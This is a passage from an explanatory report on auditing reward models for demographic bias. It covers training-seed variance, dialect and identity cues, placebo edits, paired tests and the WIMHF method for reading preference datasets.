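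Reward models trained on the same labels can differ because training involves chance. A random seed, for example, sets the scoring head's initial weights and the order of the preference pairs. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained sets of 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. Within each set, the standard deviation of accuracy on familiar data was about one percentage point or less. But when two models whose base models came from different seeds scored the same 16 new responses, their top choices differed more than half the time.

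Chance also affects scores when the base model stays the same. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten scoring heads were trained on the same labels and attached to the same frozen base model. The variance of their scores for identical responses averaged more than 4, and constant offsets between the heads didn't explain all of it. The difference between the scores of two nearly identical texts may vary less than the scores themselves, but the auditor can't assume so. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found that how well reward models resolved subtle differences in preference depended strongly on the random seed.

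An auditor who wants to draw conclusions about the labels should therefore train several models on them and calculate the error bar from the variation between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a project on language models, this variation was about twice the error bar that researchers usually report. The number of models then limits the precision. *GYROval* warns that with 11 to 20 models, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. Retraining also adds no new raters, so a quirk of the original raters will appear in every run.

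### Why one cue is not enough

A gap too large to be due to chance may still have little to do with the group the cue is meant to signal. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of this problem so far, sent 14.8 million prompts to the language models Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2. Each prompt contained a question about whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether someone was breaking the law, and the right answer never depended on the user's race or gender.

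The researchers signalled race in four ways: a first name, African American English, an earlier conversation with a real user from the group, and an explicit statement. If all four cues conveyed the same thing, they should have changed the models' answers in similar ways. Instead, the changes depended more on the kind of cue than on the race it signalled. Their correlation was about 0.98 between different races under the same kind of cue, but only about 0.66 between different kinds of cue for the same race.

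The choice of cue could also reverse the result. Tonneau and colleagues treated each combination of model and task as a separate audit, nine in all. In eight of them, Black users got higher outcomes under at least one cue and white users did under another, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. An auditor who used a single cue would have contradicted the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. These figures measure disagreement between cues, not error, because the majority isn't necessarily right.

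The results for dialect differed from the majority most often, in six of the nine audits. OLMo2's results show why this matters for the deposit example. When the researchers asked it to predict the user's race, it never predicted that a user writing in dialect was Black, but dialect changed its advice more than it changed any other model's. Grammar and vocabulary can apparently affect a model's output without any prediction about who is writing, so a reward model that scores dialect lower may be reacting to the language itself and not to race.

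An auditor can test this by writing versions of the same advice that signal race by dialect, by name or by direct statement. Similar gaps for all three cues would be evidence of a lean about race, but a gap for dialect alone would be evidence only of one about dialect. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each cue and the range across cues rather than a pooled average. Each kind of cue also needs several examples because, as Young and Matthews note, an auditor who uses one name per group can't tell an effect of the name from an effect of the group.

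### Format, placebos and planted bias

The format of an audit's questions can matter as much as the cue. FairFund-Bench, a 2026 benchmark on charitable aid, found that the same language models favoured minority applicants when they rated aid requests one at a time but penalised some of them when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, using applications in which only the names signalled race and gender.

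The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The format still determined what the audit could detect. When the models ranked four copies of one application under names of different races, they always ranked them equally. They did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties were not evidence about race in particular.

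When the ranked applications differed in quality, being listed first gave an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. The difference was within the margin of error, so the evidence suggests that format had effects about as large as the demographic ones, which is a more modest claim than the title makes.

Vohra and Ravikiran also caught a mistake in their own work. In a rerun with reworded instructions, applications with Black names seemed to score 0.32 standard deviations lower. But the rerun's schedule happened to pair Black names with weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01. An auditor of a reward model could make the same mistake by scoring only part of the material or by discarding some pairs after rewriting them.

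Most reward models score one response at a time, so order has no effect. Others take two responses in a single input. Kumar and colleagues built one of these and scored every pair in both orders, so that a preference for the first position would cancel out.

A placebo is an edit that should make no difference, such as changing a hobby. An audit needs placebos because almost any edit can change a reward model's score. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) shows that edits that preserve the meaning can reverse which of two responses a model prefers. The auditor can replace one white name with another, or an everyday word with a synonym, and record the gaps in score. A gap between Black and white names matters only if it is clearly larger than the placebo gaps. Young and Matthews measured noise in chatbots by repeating a question and seeing how much the answer changed. Repetition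 would show no noise in a reward model, because the same text always gets the same score.

An audit that finds no disparity also needs evidence that it could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in their rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 at 0.48 and one of 0.10 at 0.08, but the margin of error for the smaller one included zero. For a reward model, the auditor could subtract a known amount from the scores of one version in some of the templates. This tests the statistics, but it can't show whether a bias in the labels would have reached the scores.

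### Keeping everything else equal

Changing the dialect or tone of a text, unlike changing a name, means rewriting whole sentences. The two versions may then also differ in length, clarity or number of errors, and any of these could produce the gap in scores. The auditor can match the versions on length and have fluent speakers check that both read naturally. Tonneau and colleagues used a language model to translate their prompts into African American English and had a native speaker review the results.

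Reber and colleagues studied a case where the right answer was known in advance. They tested whether beginning a film review with a vowel affected the score a reward model gave it, which it presumably did not. They added typos only to the reviews that began with a vowel and asked GPT-4o to change only the opening, but it also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite, so a simple comparison would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

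The researchers' solution, which they call RATE, was to rewrite the text twice. GPT-4o changed the opening back to a vowel, and this second rewrite, also free of typos, scored −5.6 as well. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero because both contain the same unwanted changes.

RATE assumes that unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and affect the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. This is plausible for typos but doubtful for dialect. A language model may make a text more formal when translating it into standard English, and may make it more casual or introduce stereotypes when translating it into dialect. These changes would not cancel out, so dialect pairs still need human review.

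### When the cue is in the prompt

The cue is harder to place when auditing a reward model than when auditing an employer. A chatbot has no race or gender, so a response beginning "I am a woman." is odd, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their sentences don't resemble what raters normally see. Putting the cue in the prompt is more natural, because users often reveal who they are there, but then the two scores belong to different prompts and have no common scale.

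*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested a widely used reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned a white or a Black person. The right answer was the same for both. When the model scored identical responses under each prompt, the score was higher under the prompt that mentioned a white person in 69% of cases, by 0.243 on average.

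It is tempting to interpret this as a preference for white users, but the labels bear only on how responses compare under the same prompt. Let W and B be the two prompts, and w and b responses that a language model wrote for each of them. The auditor can calculate

[r(W, w) − r(W, b)] − [r(B, w) − r(B, b)]

Each bracket compares two responses to a single prompt, so the arbitrary constants cancel. Demir and colleagues found that responses written for the white prompt scored 0.331 higher under that prompt than under the Black prompt, while responses written for the Black prompt scored 0.153 higher under the white prompt. The expression above equals the difference, about 0.18. The reward model therefore slightly favoured responses written for the person in the prompt, and this preference, unlike the constants, can affect which response to a prompt scores higher.

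Another option is to keep the prompt the same and put the cue in the response where it fits naturally, for example as the name of a character in a story or of the sender in a letter that the user asked for.

### Which weaknesses of human audits remain?

Comparing raw scores avoids the unequal-variance problem that Heckman and Siegelman identified, because that problem comes from a hiring threshold and raw scores have none. The problem returns if the auditor counts how many responses score above a cutoff. A version of it can also affect the labels, because raters have to choose one response or the other. If they judge responses in dialect less consistently than those in standard English, their choices will be closer to 50-50, and the model will learn a smaller gap than their average opinion would justify.

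Scores also reveal differences that a yes-or-no answer would hide. Salinas and colleagues suspect that an earlier audit of language models found no racial bias partly because it recorded only such answers. But because scores are this sensitive, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant with enough templates, so the auditor has to judge its size against the placebos.

As in audits of employers, it is uncertain what a cue signals, because a name can suggest social class as well as race. A reward model may also interpret the cue differently from the raters. In Tonneau and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 identified a user as Black in 99.4% of cases when the prompt said so, but in at most 11.2% when the only cue was a first name. Bertrand and Mullainathan could pretest their names on people in Chicago, but an auditor of a reward model needs two pretests. One should use people similar to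 the raters, to find out what the cue would have meant to the raters. The other should use the base model, because a reward model outputs only a score, which doesn't show what group it associates with a name.

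## What have paired tests of reward models found?

Paired tests show that reward models' scores shift with signs of who is writing or who a text is about, such as dialect, statements of identity and the names of groups. But the direction of the shift often depends on the texts or the training data, and hardly any tests have involved the raters whose labels trained the models.

### Dialect

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, ran the test closest to the deposit example. They used the 1,843 items without computer code from RewardBench, a standard benchmark in which each prompt comes with a better response and a worse one. They used a program to translate the prompts and responses into African American English, which they call African American Language, and gave the original and translated versions to 17 reward models of roughly 2 to 20 billion parameters.

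The first measure was how often each model scored the better response higher. All 17 models did so less often in dialect than in standard English. The drop ranged from 1 to 7 percentage points, averaged 4, and was statistically significant for 12 models. For example, when the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model scored a refusal above the answer "1234" in standard English but below it in dialect. Because both responses in each pair were in the same dialect, the drop shows that the models distinguish good responses from bad ones less reliably in dialect, not that they penalize dialect.

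Mire and colleagues then compared the scores of the two versions directly. All 17 models scored standard English higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. The cleanest comparison changed only the response. When the prompt was in standard English, the models scored the standard response higher by 0.39 to 0.96. The gap was almost as large when the prompt was in dialect, at 0.34 to 0.85. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to answer in standard English even when the user writes in dialect.

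The results were very different for the 2,365 pairs of texts written by people in Mire and colleagues' study. Most pairs consisted of a tweet in African American English and a person's rewrite of it in standard English. The rest came from other online sources and transcribed speech. Six models scored standard English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no significant difference. The gaps ranged from 0.34 in favour of standard English to 0.65 in favour of the dialect.

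### What did the translation add besides dialect?

The translation program first applies ten grammar rules, such as dropping "is" from "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?". Three speakers of the dialect checked these rules on more than 2,500 sentence pairs and judged at least 91% of each rule's changes acceptable. The program then applies ten pronunciation rules, which respell words as they might sound. Linguistics students who speak the dialect gave these translations 4.69 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

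The respellings are often strange. "Upload" became "uploat", "diversity" became "divusity", and "lift each other up" became "lift eat otha up". Few people write like this in any dialect, so the reward models may have been penalising misspellings.

Spelling can greatly affect a reward model's score. In Reber and colleagues' experiment, the film review that lost two points for its typos had typos in 30% of its words. The reward model in that experiment, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, was also one of the 17 that Mire and colleagues tested. It favoured standard English by 0.71 standard deviations on the machine-translated pairs, but by only 0.05 on the pairs written by people.

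Mire and colleagues also ran a classifier that estimates how closely a text resembles African American English. The better responses in RewardBench scored 0.06 on average before translation and 0.10 after. The human-written dialect tweets scored 0.39, and their standard English versions scored 0.19, higher than the translated responses. The classifier was trained on tweets, so it may partly respond to their topics and informality, but the translations were still far from real dialect writing.

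The human-written pairs have problems too. Tweets aren't answers to prompts, so Mire and colleagues scored them with an empty prompt, and they acknowledge that the effect on the scores is unknown. Some of the spread may also come from the type of model. Five of the 17 were trained by direct preference optimization, which trains the chatbot itself on preference pairs, without a separate scoring head. Their scores are calculated from how much more probable the text is under the trained model than under the original one. The three models that favoured dialect most, with gaps of 0.44 to 0.65, are all of this type. Among the 12 ordinary reward models, the gaps ranged only from 0.26 in favour of dialect to 0.33 in favour of standard English.

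The dialect text is the rewrite in the RewardBench pairs, but the standard English text is the rewrite in the tweet pairs. If rewriting makes text less natural and reward models penalise that, they would penalise dialect in the first set and standard English in the second, which could explain part of the disagreement between the two sets. A better test would use advice that dialect speakers wrote in answer to real prompts, and Mire and colleagues call for such a dataset.

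### Did the raters penalise dialect?

Even a perfect translation would have told us little about the raters, because they had seen almost no dialect. Mire and colleagues ran the same classifier on the public datasets that trained 13 of the models and found average scores between 0.05 and 0.08. They suggest this scarcity partly explains the drop in accuracy. It also gave the models few choices between dialect and standard English from which to learn a preference.

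Some of the models did not learn from human feedback. One of them, llama-3-tulu-2-8b-uf-mean-rm, learned from GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback, and its gap of 0.93 on the translated texts was the third largest of the 17.

A more likely explanation is that reward models give lower scores to text unlike their training data. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) found that nine language models not yet trained on preferences predicted African American English less accurately than the same text in standard English. Yang also measured how each text would change a model's parameters in training. By this measure, switching to dialect was about as disruptive as deleting 15% of the characters.

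Yang also tested ten reward models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on reasoning problems, changing the dialect of the question but not the correct answer. For eight of the models, the average score gap between dialects was too large to be due to chance, but its direction depended on the subject. The answers scored higher when algorithm problems were in standard English and when logic and planning problems were in dialect. None of these gaps exceeded 0.25 standard deviations.

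These results neither confirm nor contradict those of Mire and colleagues. The dialect was in the prompt, and each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant that may account for all of the gaps.

### Statements of identity

Kumar and colleagues tested a more explicit cue, statements such as "I am a woman." at the start of an answer, and defined two measures of its effect. Let M(q, a, b) be 1 if the reward model prefers answer a to answer b for question q, and 0 otherwise. For two opening statements p₁ and p₂, the *auto-influence* is the size of

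ω = (average of M(q, p₁ + a, p₂ + a)) − 0.5

Both answers are the same apart from the opening, so ω is simply the win rate minus one half, and it is zero if the model has no preference. The *cross-influence* is the size of

α = acc(p₁, p₂) − acc(none, none)

acc(p₁, p₂) is the share of pairs in which the model still picks the better answer when p₁ precedes the better answer and p₂ precedes the worse one. A model can have a high auto-influence and a low cross-influence if the statement determines which of two equal answers it picks but rarely outweighs a difference in quality.

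Kumar and colleagues built a reward model from Llama 2 7B and trained it on votes from a legal advice forum. An answer beginning "I am a woman." scored higher than the same answer without the statement 98.8% of the time. When the statement preceded only the worse of two answers, the model's accuracy fell by 18 points from its usual 79%.

It is tempting to conclude that the forum's voters favoured women. But every statement that Kumar and colleagues tried had a similar effect:

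| Opening statement | Win rate over the same answer without it |
|---|---|
| "I am black." | 99.4% |
| "I am a woman." | 98.8% |
| "I am hispanic." | 94.7% |
| "I am a man." | 93.0% |
| "I am white." | 90.6% |

Most of the gain therefore has little to do with any particular group. Each statement also signals that the writer is speaking from personal experience. On an advice forum, a comment that begins "I am a" may well continue with "lawyer" or "landlord", and readers may reward such experience. Kumar and colleagues didn't include a control statement such as "I am a runner", which would have shown how much of the gain comes from the words "I am a" alone.

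Comparisons between two statements are more informative because both answers have the same kind of opening. "I am black." beat "I am white." 79% of the time. But each group had only one wording, so the result could be due to the particular words rather than the group.

Kumar and colleagues repeated the test with other training data and found the opposite pattern:

| Training data | Gender | Race |
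|---|---|---|
| Four Reddit forums | Woman highest, no statement lowest | Black, then Hispanic, white, no statement |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | No statement, then woman, then man | No statement and white, then Hispanic, then Black |

The results for race were less consistent than those for gender in both cases. The reversal may partly be because people wrote the Reddit comments, while a chatbot wrote the responses in Anthropic's data. Raters would have good reason to prefer a chatbot's answer without such a statement. This doesn't explain why "I am white." beat "I am black.", which Kumar and colleagues read as a sign of human bias.

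The training data clearly matters, since the same base models produced opposite patterns on different data. Kumar and colleagues also tested the base models before any training on labels, by prompting them to say which of two answers was better. Each had its own pattern; for example, Flan-T5-Large strongly favoured "white" over "hispanic", and Falcon-7B did the reverse. After training on Reddit votes, all the models favoured "woman" and "black". Kumar and colleagues conclude that the bias comes largely from the datasets. The comparison supports this but isn't exact, because a base model's reply to a prompt and a reward model's score are different measurements.

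A reward model can pick up a bias from its dataset that the labels don't express. To reduce bias in their models, Kumar and colleagues retrained them on extra copies of the pairs, with randomly chosen statements in front of the answers. Because the statements were random, the labels in these copies gave no reason to favour any of them. The retrained models were almost neutral between "woman" and "man", but they clearly favoured answers with no statement. Win rates don't measure margins, so the margins may have been tiny. But an auditor who saw only the win rates could have attributed this preference to the raters, although their labels didn't express it.

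The Reddit labels are also an unusual record of what people think, because they come from upvotes, which depend partly on how many readers saw a comment, and because the voters never compared the same comment with and without a statement of identity.

For gender, as for race, Demir and colleagues' reward model slightly preferred responses written for the person in the prompt. It scored identical responses higher when the prompt mentioned a man instead of a woman in 73.8% of cases, by 0.236 on average, which seems to contradict the results from Reddit. But as with race, only the change in this gap from one set of responses to the other is meaningful. Responses written for the male prompt scored 0.379 higher with that prompt than with the female one, while responses written for the female prompt scored only 0.088 higher with the male one. The difference of about 0.29 reflects the preference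 for matching responses rather than a preference for men.

### Every word as an answer

Christian and colleagues tested ten reward models without using pairs. Each model scored every token (word or word fragment) in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models based on Google's Gemma 2 had about 256,000 tokens and those based on Llama 3 about 128,000.

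Even two models from the same developer scored tokens differently. The highest-scoring tokens were forms of "love" for the Gemma-based model and "freedom" for the Llama-based one. Most of the Gemma-based model's lowest-scoring tokens were slurs and words for violence, while most of the Llama-based model's were fragments of computer code.

Words for minority groups also scored near the bottom. The Gemma-based model gave "blacks" a score of −9.25, compared with an average of −5.28 for all tokens and 4.59 for the highest-scoring token. The word was among the lowest two dozen, just above "killers". The Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" its second-lowest score.

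Christian and colleagues suggest that names of groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe responses that raters reject. The model would then learn to give the name itself a low score. Hate-speech detectors make a similar mistake when they flag harmless sentences for containing the word "Muslim". The explanation is plausible but still a conjecture, and testing it would require counting how often these words occur in chosen and rejected responses.

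If it is correct, the scores could suggest the opposite of what the raters valued. Suppose raters consistently reject responses that insult gay people. The word "homosexuals" will appear in many of the rejected responses and few of the chosen ones. A reward model trained on these labels may give the word a low score because the raters objected to prejudice.

A further result suggests that the low scores reflect avoidance of these words rather than hostility. Christian and colleagues searched for the short token sequences that one model scored lowest. "Jews" appeared among them both when the question asked for the greatest thing ever and when it asked for the worst. A model that had learned hostility to Jews should have scored the word low for the first question but high for the second.

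The search also lacks the controls of a paired test. "Blacks" is a poor answer to the question for reasons unrelated to race, and "pathologist" received the same score. A fair test would compare "blacks" with "whites" and "homosexuals" with "heterosexuals". How common a word is can matter too. After controlling for how positive or negative the words were, Christian and colleagues found that more common words scored higher in five of the ten models for the "greatest" question and in eight for the "worst" question. Raters also normally compare whole responses, so their labels provide little information about single words.

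Christian and colleagues compared the scores with human opinion using EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two Wikipedia topics they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices about more than 7,000 topics. The ten reward models scored these topics as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept.

The models agreed with one another more than with the website's users. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The average between two models was 0.55, so they put about 78% of pairs of topics in the same order. The average between the models and the users was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs.

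The largest disagreements included "Black people", which the users ranked about 203rd and the models 6,591st on average. The gap was almost as large for "Human sexual activity", which the users ranked 45th and the models 5,913th. This fits the idea that the models learned to avoid sensitive subjects in general. Christian and colleagues note that a word for a group or for sex may be fine in one context and harmful in another, and that a one-word answer gives the model no context.

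The models don't reproduce the opinions of EloEverything's users, but those users are volunteers, not the raters. Visitors to the website also see pictures and choose what they personally rank higher, whereas raters judge which response is better for a chatbot to give.

### Showing people the same pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compared reward models' preferences with people's judgments on length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, which is closer to what an auditor needs. Across the five features, the models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of cases. They disagreed about 15% of the time on lists, but more than half the time on jargon and vagueness.

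On average, the amount of a feature correlated slightly negatively with people's approval (−0.12) but positively with the reward model's (+0.36). *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also reports on 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one response in a pair contained jargon, the original raters chose it 54.4% of the time. They therefore leaned slightly toward jargon, although the new judges did not favour it when little else differed. One possible reason is that responses with jargon were also better in other ways, such as being more detailed. If so, the original raters chose the detail, and the model learned to reward the jargon.

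The new judges, mostly crowdworkers in the United States and the United Kingdom, may have had different tastes from the original raters or followed different instructions. But the result shows that a weak tendency in the labels can accompany a much stronger preference in the model, even for a feature people don't like for its own sake.

### Where the findings agree and conflict

| Cue | Which version scored higher |
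|---|---|
| Dialect, machine-translated (Mire and colleagues) | Standard English in all 17 models |
| Dialect, written by people (Mire and colleagues) | Dialect in nine models, standard English in six |
| Dialect in the question (Yang) | Depends on the subject |
| "I am black." or "I am white.", Reddit votes (Kumar and colleagues) | "I am black." |
| "I am black." or "I am white.", Anthropic data (Kumar and colleagues) | "I am white." |

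In all of these tests, a cue could change the score of a text whose content stayed the same, but the results otherwise show no single pattern. Machine-translated dialect lowered scores, dialect written by people raised them in about half the models, and the statement "I am black." raised them in models trained on Reddit votes. These results don't fit a general dislike of Black people learned from the raters, which should have made the dialect, the statement and the word "blacks" all lower scores.

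The studies used different models and datasets, which may explain some of the conflict. But Tonneau and colleagues saw similar reversals between cues within a single language model. The simplest explanation is that reward models respond to more specific features, such as unusual spelling, a personal opening or a word that often appears in offensive text. Each can be linked to a group without being a judgment of it.

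A consistent bias against a group would not have to come from raters either. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested models that score images, using matched pictures of people who differed mainly in race or gender. HPS, a model trained on people's rankings of images, generally scored pictures of white people highest. But CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions and not on such rankings, generally scored pictures of Black people lowest. HPS was built from CLIP, so its bias toward white people may have existed before any rater ranked an image.

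## What can be read directly from preference datasets?

A researcher who has the labels can study them without a reward model, which avoids any bias from the base model. But the labels are hard to interpret because a preference dataset holds tens of thousands of choices between long texts and rarely includes the reasons for them. The older approach was to pick a feature in advance, such as length or politeness, and count how often raters chose the response with more of it, but this misses any feature that nobody thought to look for. Two newer methods search for features automatically. One uses statistics on the texts, and the other has a language model write down the rules that the raters seem to follow.

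### How WIMHF works

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced the statistical method, called WIMHF. It has three steps, and only the last uses the labels.

The first step describes how the two responses in each pair differ. An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Subtracting one list from the other captures the difference in meaning, but in a form that people cannot read. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to compress this difference into 32 numbers and rebuild it from them. Movva and colleagues limit it to an average of about four nonzero numbers per pair, which pushes each number to represent one recognisable kind of difference, or feature, such as the use of emojis. A positive value means that response A has more of the feature, and a negative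 value means that response B does.

In the second step, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of how the two responses in each pair differ. Another model, given only this description, then judges which response in each of 300 other pairs fits it better. Movva and colleagues drop the feature if these judgments don't correlate with the feature's values.

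The third step tests whether each feature predicts the raters' choices, using logistic regression:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ is the sigmoid function from the Bradley-Terry model. β measures how the feature changes the odds of being chosen when the difference in length stays the same. Without this control, any feature more common in longer responses would look popular, because raters in many datasets favour length.

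Movva and colleagues report each effect as the predicted chance that response A wins when A has more of the feature, minus the chance that A wins when B has more. They assign the labels A and B at random, so an effect of −30 points means that the response with more of the feature wins about 35% of the time and the other about 65%.

### How much do the features explain?

Movva and colleagues compared the features' predictions with those of a reward model trained on the same labels. They used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pair in which response A won gets a higher prediction for A than a randomly chosen pair in which response B won. Guessing gives 0.5. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, so a handful of readable features gives about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

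The share varied widely between datasets. It was 93% for LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' replies, but only 30% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The list of features therefore leaves out most of what is predictable about the HH-RLHF raters' choices.

Features that predict better tend to be harder to interpret. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) applied the same approach to choices made by language models. Training the features to predict those choices raised AUC from 0.61–0.67 to 0.81–0.84. But at most 6 of these 32 features had a description that passed the test, compared with 18 of the 32 trained without the choices.

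Another check used the explanations that many raters gave for their choices in Community Alignment, the dataset that *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes. For 5,000 pairs, a language model judged whether the rater's explanation mentioned any of the four or so features active in that pair. Explanations did so in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. For example, one rater wrote that the list format made a cycling route easier to follow, and the top feature for that pair was the use of lists. However, the language model was told to ignore whether a feature counted for or against a response, so a match shows only that the rater and the method picked out the same topic.

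### What the labels favour

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets, leaving out questions with an objectively correct answer. The table shows the effects in percentage points, after controlling for length.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Effect on being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists or bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Complies with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
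| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Some of these effects overlap. Each regression includes only one feature and length, so the −31 for refusals on LMArena and the −21 for cautious, noncommittal answers probably reflect many of the same votes.

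The same feature can also have opposite effects in different datasets. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. The raters may still have had similar senses of humour, since a joke from a stranger on a forum is different from a joke from a chatbot that someone has asked for help.

The contrast over harmful requests looks more like a difference in values, but much of it may come from the task. When Movva and colleagues read the LMArena pairs with the strongest refusals, they found that voters overwhelmingly preferred the response that complied, even when it was sexual or toxic. LMArena's voters write their own prompts, and people who ask for something usually want to get it. In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, by contrast, raters judged pairs for harmlessness. Even in HH-RLHF, an effect of −14 means that the more compliant response won about 43% of the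 time.

The reward model learns these patterns from the labels. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained the reward model again. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a benchmark on which guessing gives 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, while its accuracy on other subjects stayed about the same. Because only the labels had changed, the original labels must have caused much of the model's tendency to score safe answers low. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports that when a model was trained by direct preference optimization, features more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones tended to become more common in its output.

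### Measurable and expressed preferences

Labels give information only about features on which the paired responses differ. Movva and colleagues call these features a dataset's *measurable preferences*. The *expressed preferences* are those that raters favour or disfavour in their labels. The first two steps of WIMHF find the measurable preferences, so a developer can check them before paying any raters.

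What a preference dataset can measure depends mostly on how its developer produced the responses. Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came independently from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all. For Community Alignment, the researchers asked one model for several responses that "represent diverse values", and these differ in content, such as whether they mention social justice or suggest a cheap or a luxurious option. Differences between the preferences expressed in the two datasets therefore partly reflect how the responses were generated.

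Important values can be missing from a preference dataset altogether. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* uses two scales from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from concern with economic and physical security to concern with self-expression. The 15,000 people surveyed for the paper, in five countries, varied widely on both scales, but the 21 language models tested nearly always gave secular, self-expressive answers in English. When the researchers drew four responses from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional one. Asking for responses with diverse values in a single request raised this to 60%.

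### A worked example

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* illustrates the problem with a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." A model could express hope that the user's faith will bring strength, or say that healing takes time. Suppose all the raters are devout and would choose the spiritual reply, but every pair they see contains two secular replies.

A very simple reward model makes the consequence clear. Let s be 1 for a spiritual reply and 0 for a secular one, let h measure how helpful the reply is otherwise, and let the score be

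r = ws + vh

where w and v are weights that the model learns. Under the Bradley-Terry model, only the difference between two scores matters:

r(A) − r(B) = w(s(A) − s(B)) + v(h(A) − h(B))

Both replies in every pair are secular, so s(A) − s(B) is always 0 and w has no effect on the predictions. A model with w = 2 and a model with w = −2 therefore predict every label equally well. But for a spiritual and a secular reply that are equally helpful, the first model predicts that 88% of raters would choose the spiritual one, and the second predicts 12%. More labels of the same kind would never show which model is right.

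In this simple model, nothing in the labels moves w during training, so it stays near its starting value. A real reward model has no separate weight for spirituality, so what it learns about other features can change how it scores spiritual replies. If raters preferred practical advice, and the base model represents spiritual comfort as the opposite of practical advice, the scores of spiritual replies would fall even if every rater was devout. In both cases, the score is an extrapolation to a comparison that no rater made.

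*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* also tested this with a rater whose values were known. The researchers had GPT-4o label responses to PRISM's prompts by always choosing the one closer to a single value, such as tradition, and then trained chatbots on the labels. When the responses were ordinary ones, even from 21 different models, the trained chatbots expressed the value hardly more than the originals did, and GPT-4o preferred them only about half the time. When the responses were deliberately varied, it preferred the trained chatbots about 70% to 90% of the time. An outsider who saw only the first group of chatbots could have concluded that the rater didn't care about tradition, even though it had chosen responses solely by their closeness to tradition.

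Scores for dialect are also largely extrapolation, because the datasets used to train Mire and colleagues' reward models contained almost no dialect. WIMHF would be a poor way to discover such a gap, because it uses only 32 features for a whole dataset and can leave out something that varies in just a few hundred pairs. An auditor interested in a particular cue should directly count the pairs that differ on it.

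### Features that vary together

A feature can vary in the pairs and still be impossible to interpret. The effect of −34 for sustainability in Community Alignment seems to come from raters rejecting answers that were off the point. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, because 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response recommended renting or buying second-hand for the planet's sake. Another wanted to build a first website and got advice about hosting with renewable energy. The request for diverse values had apparently led the language model to bring up sustainability where nobody had asked about it.

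In the data, responses that mentioned sustainability also tended to miss the point. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to penalise either one. If it learned to penalise mentions of sustainability, it would give those responses lower scores even when the user had asked how to cut their carbon emissions.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) measured how much damage such correlations do in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. They took responses already rated for truthfulness and instruction-following, and labeled them using a known rule that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. They then trained reward models on sets of pairs in which the two qualities were correlated to different degrees.

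| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy when the two qualities pull apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

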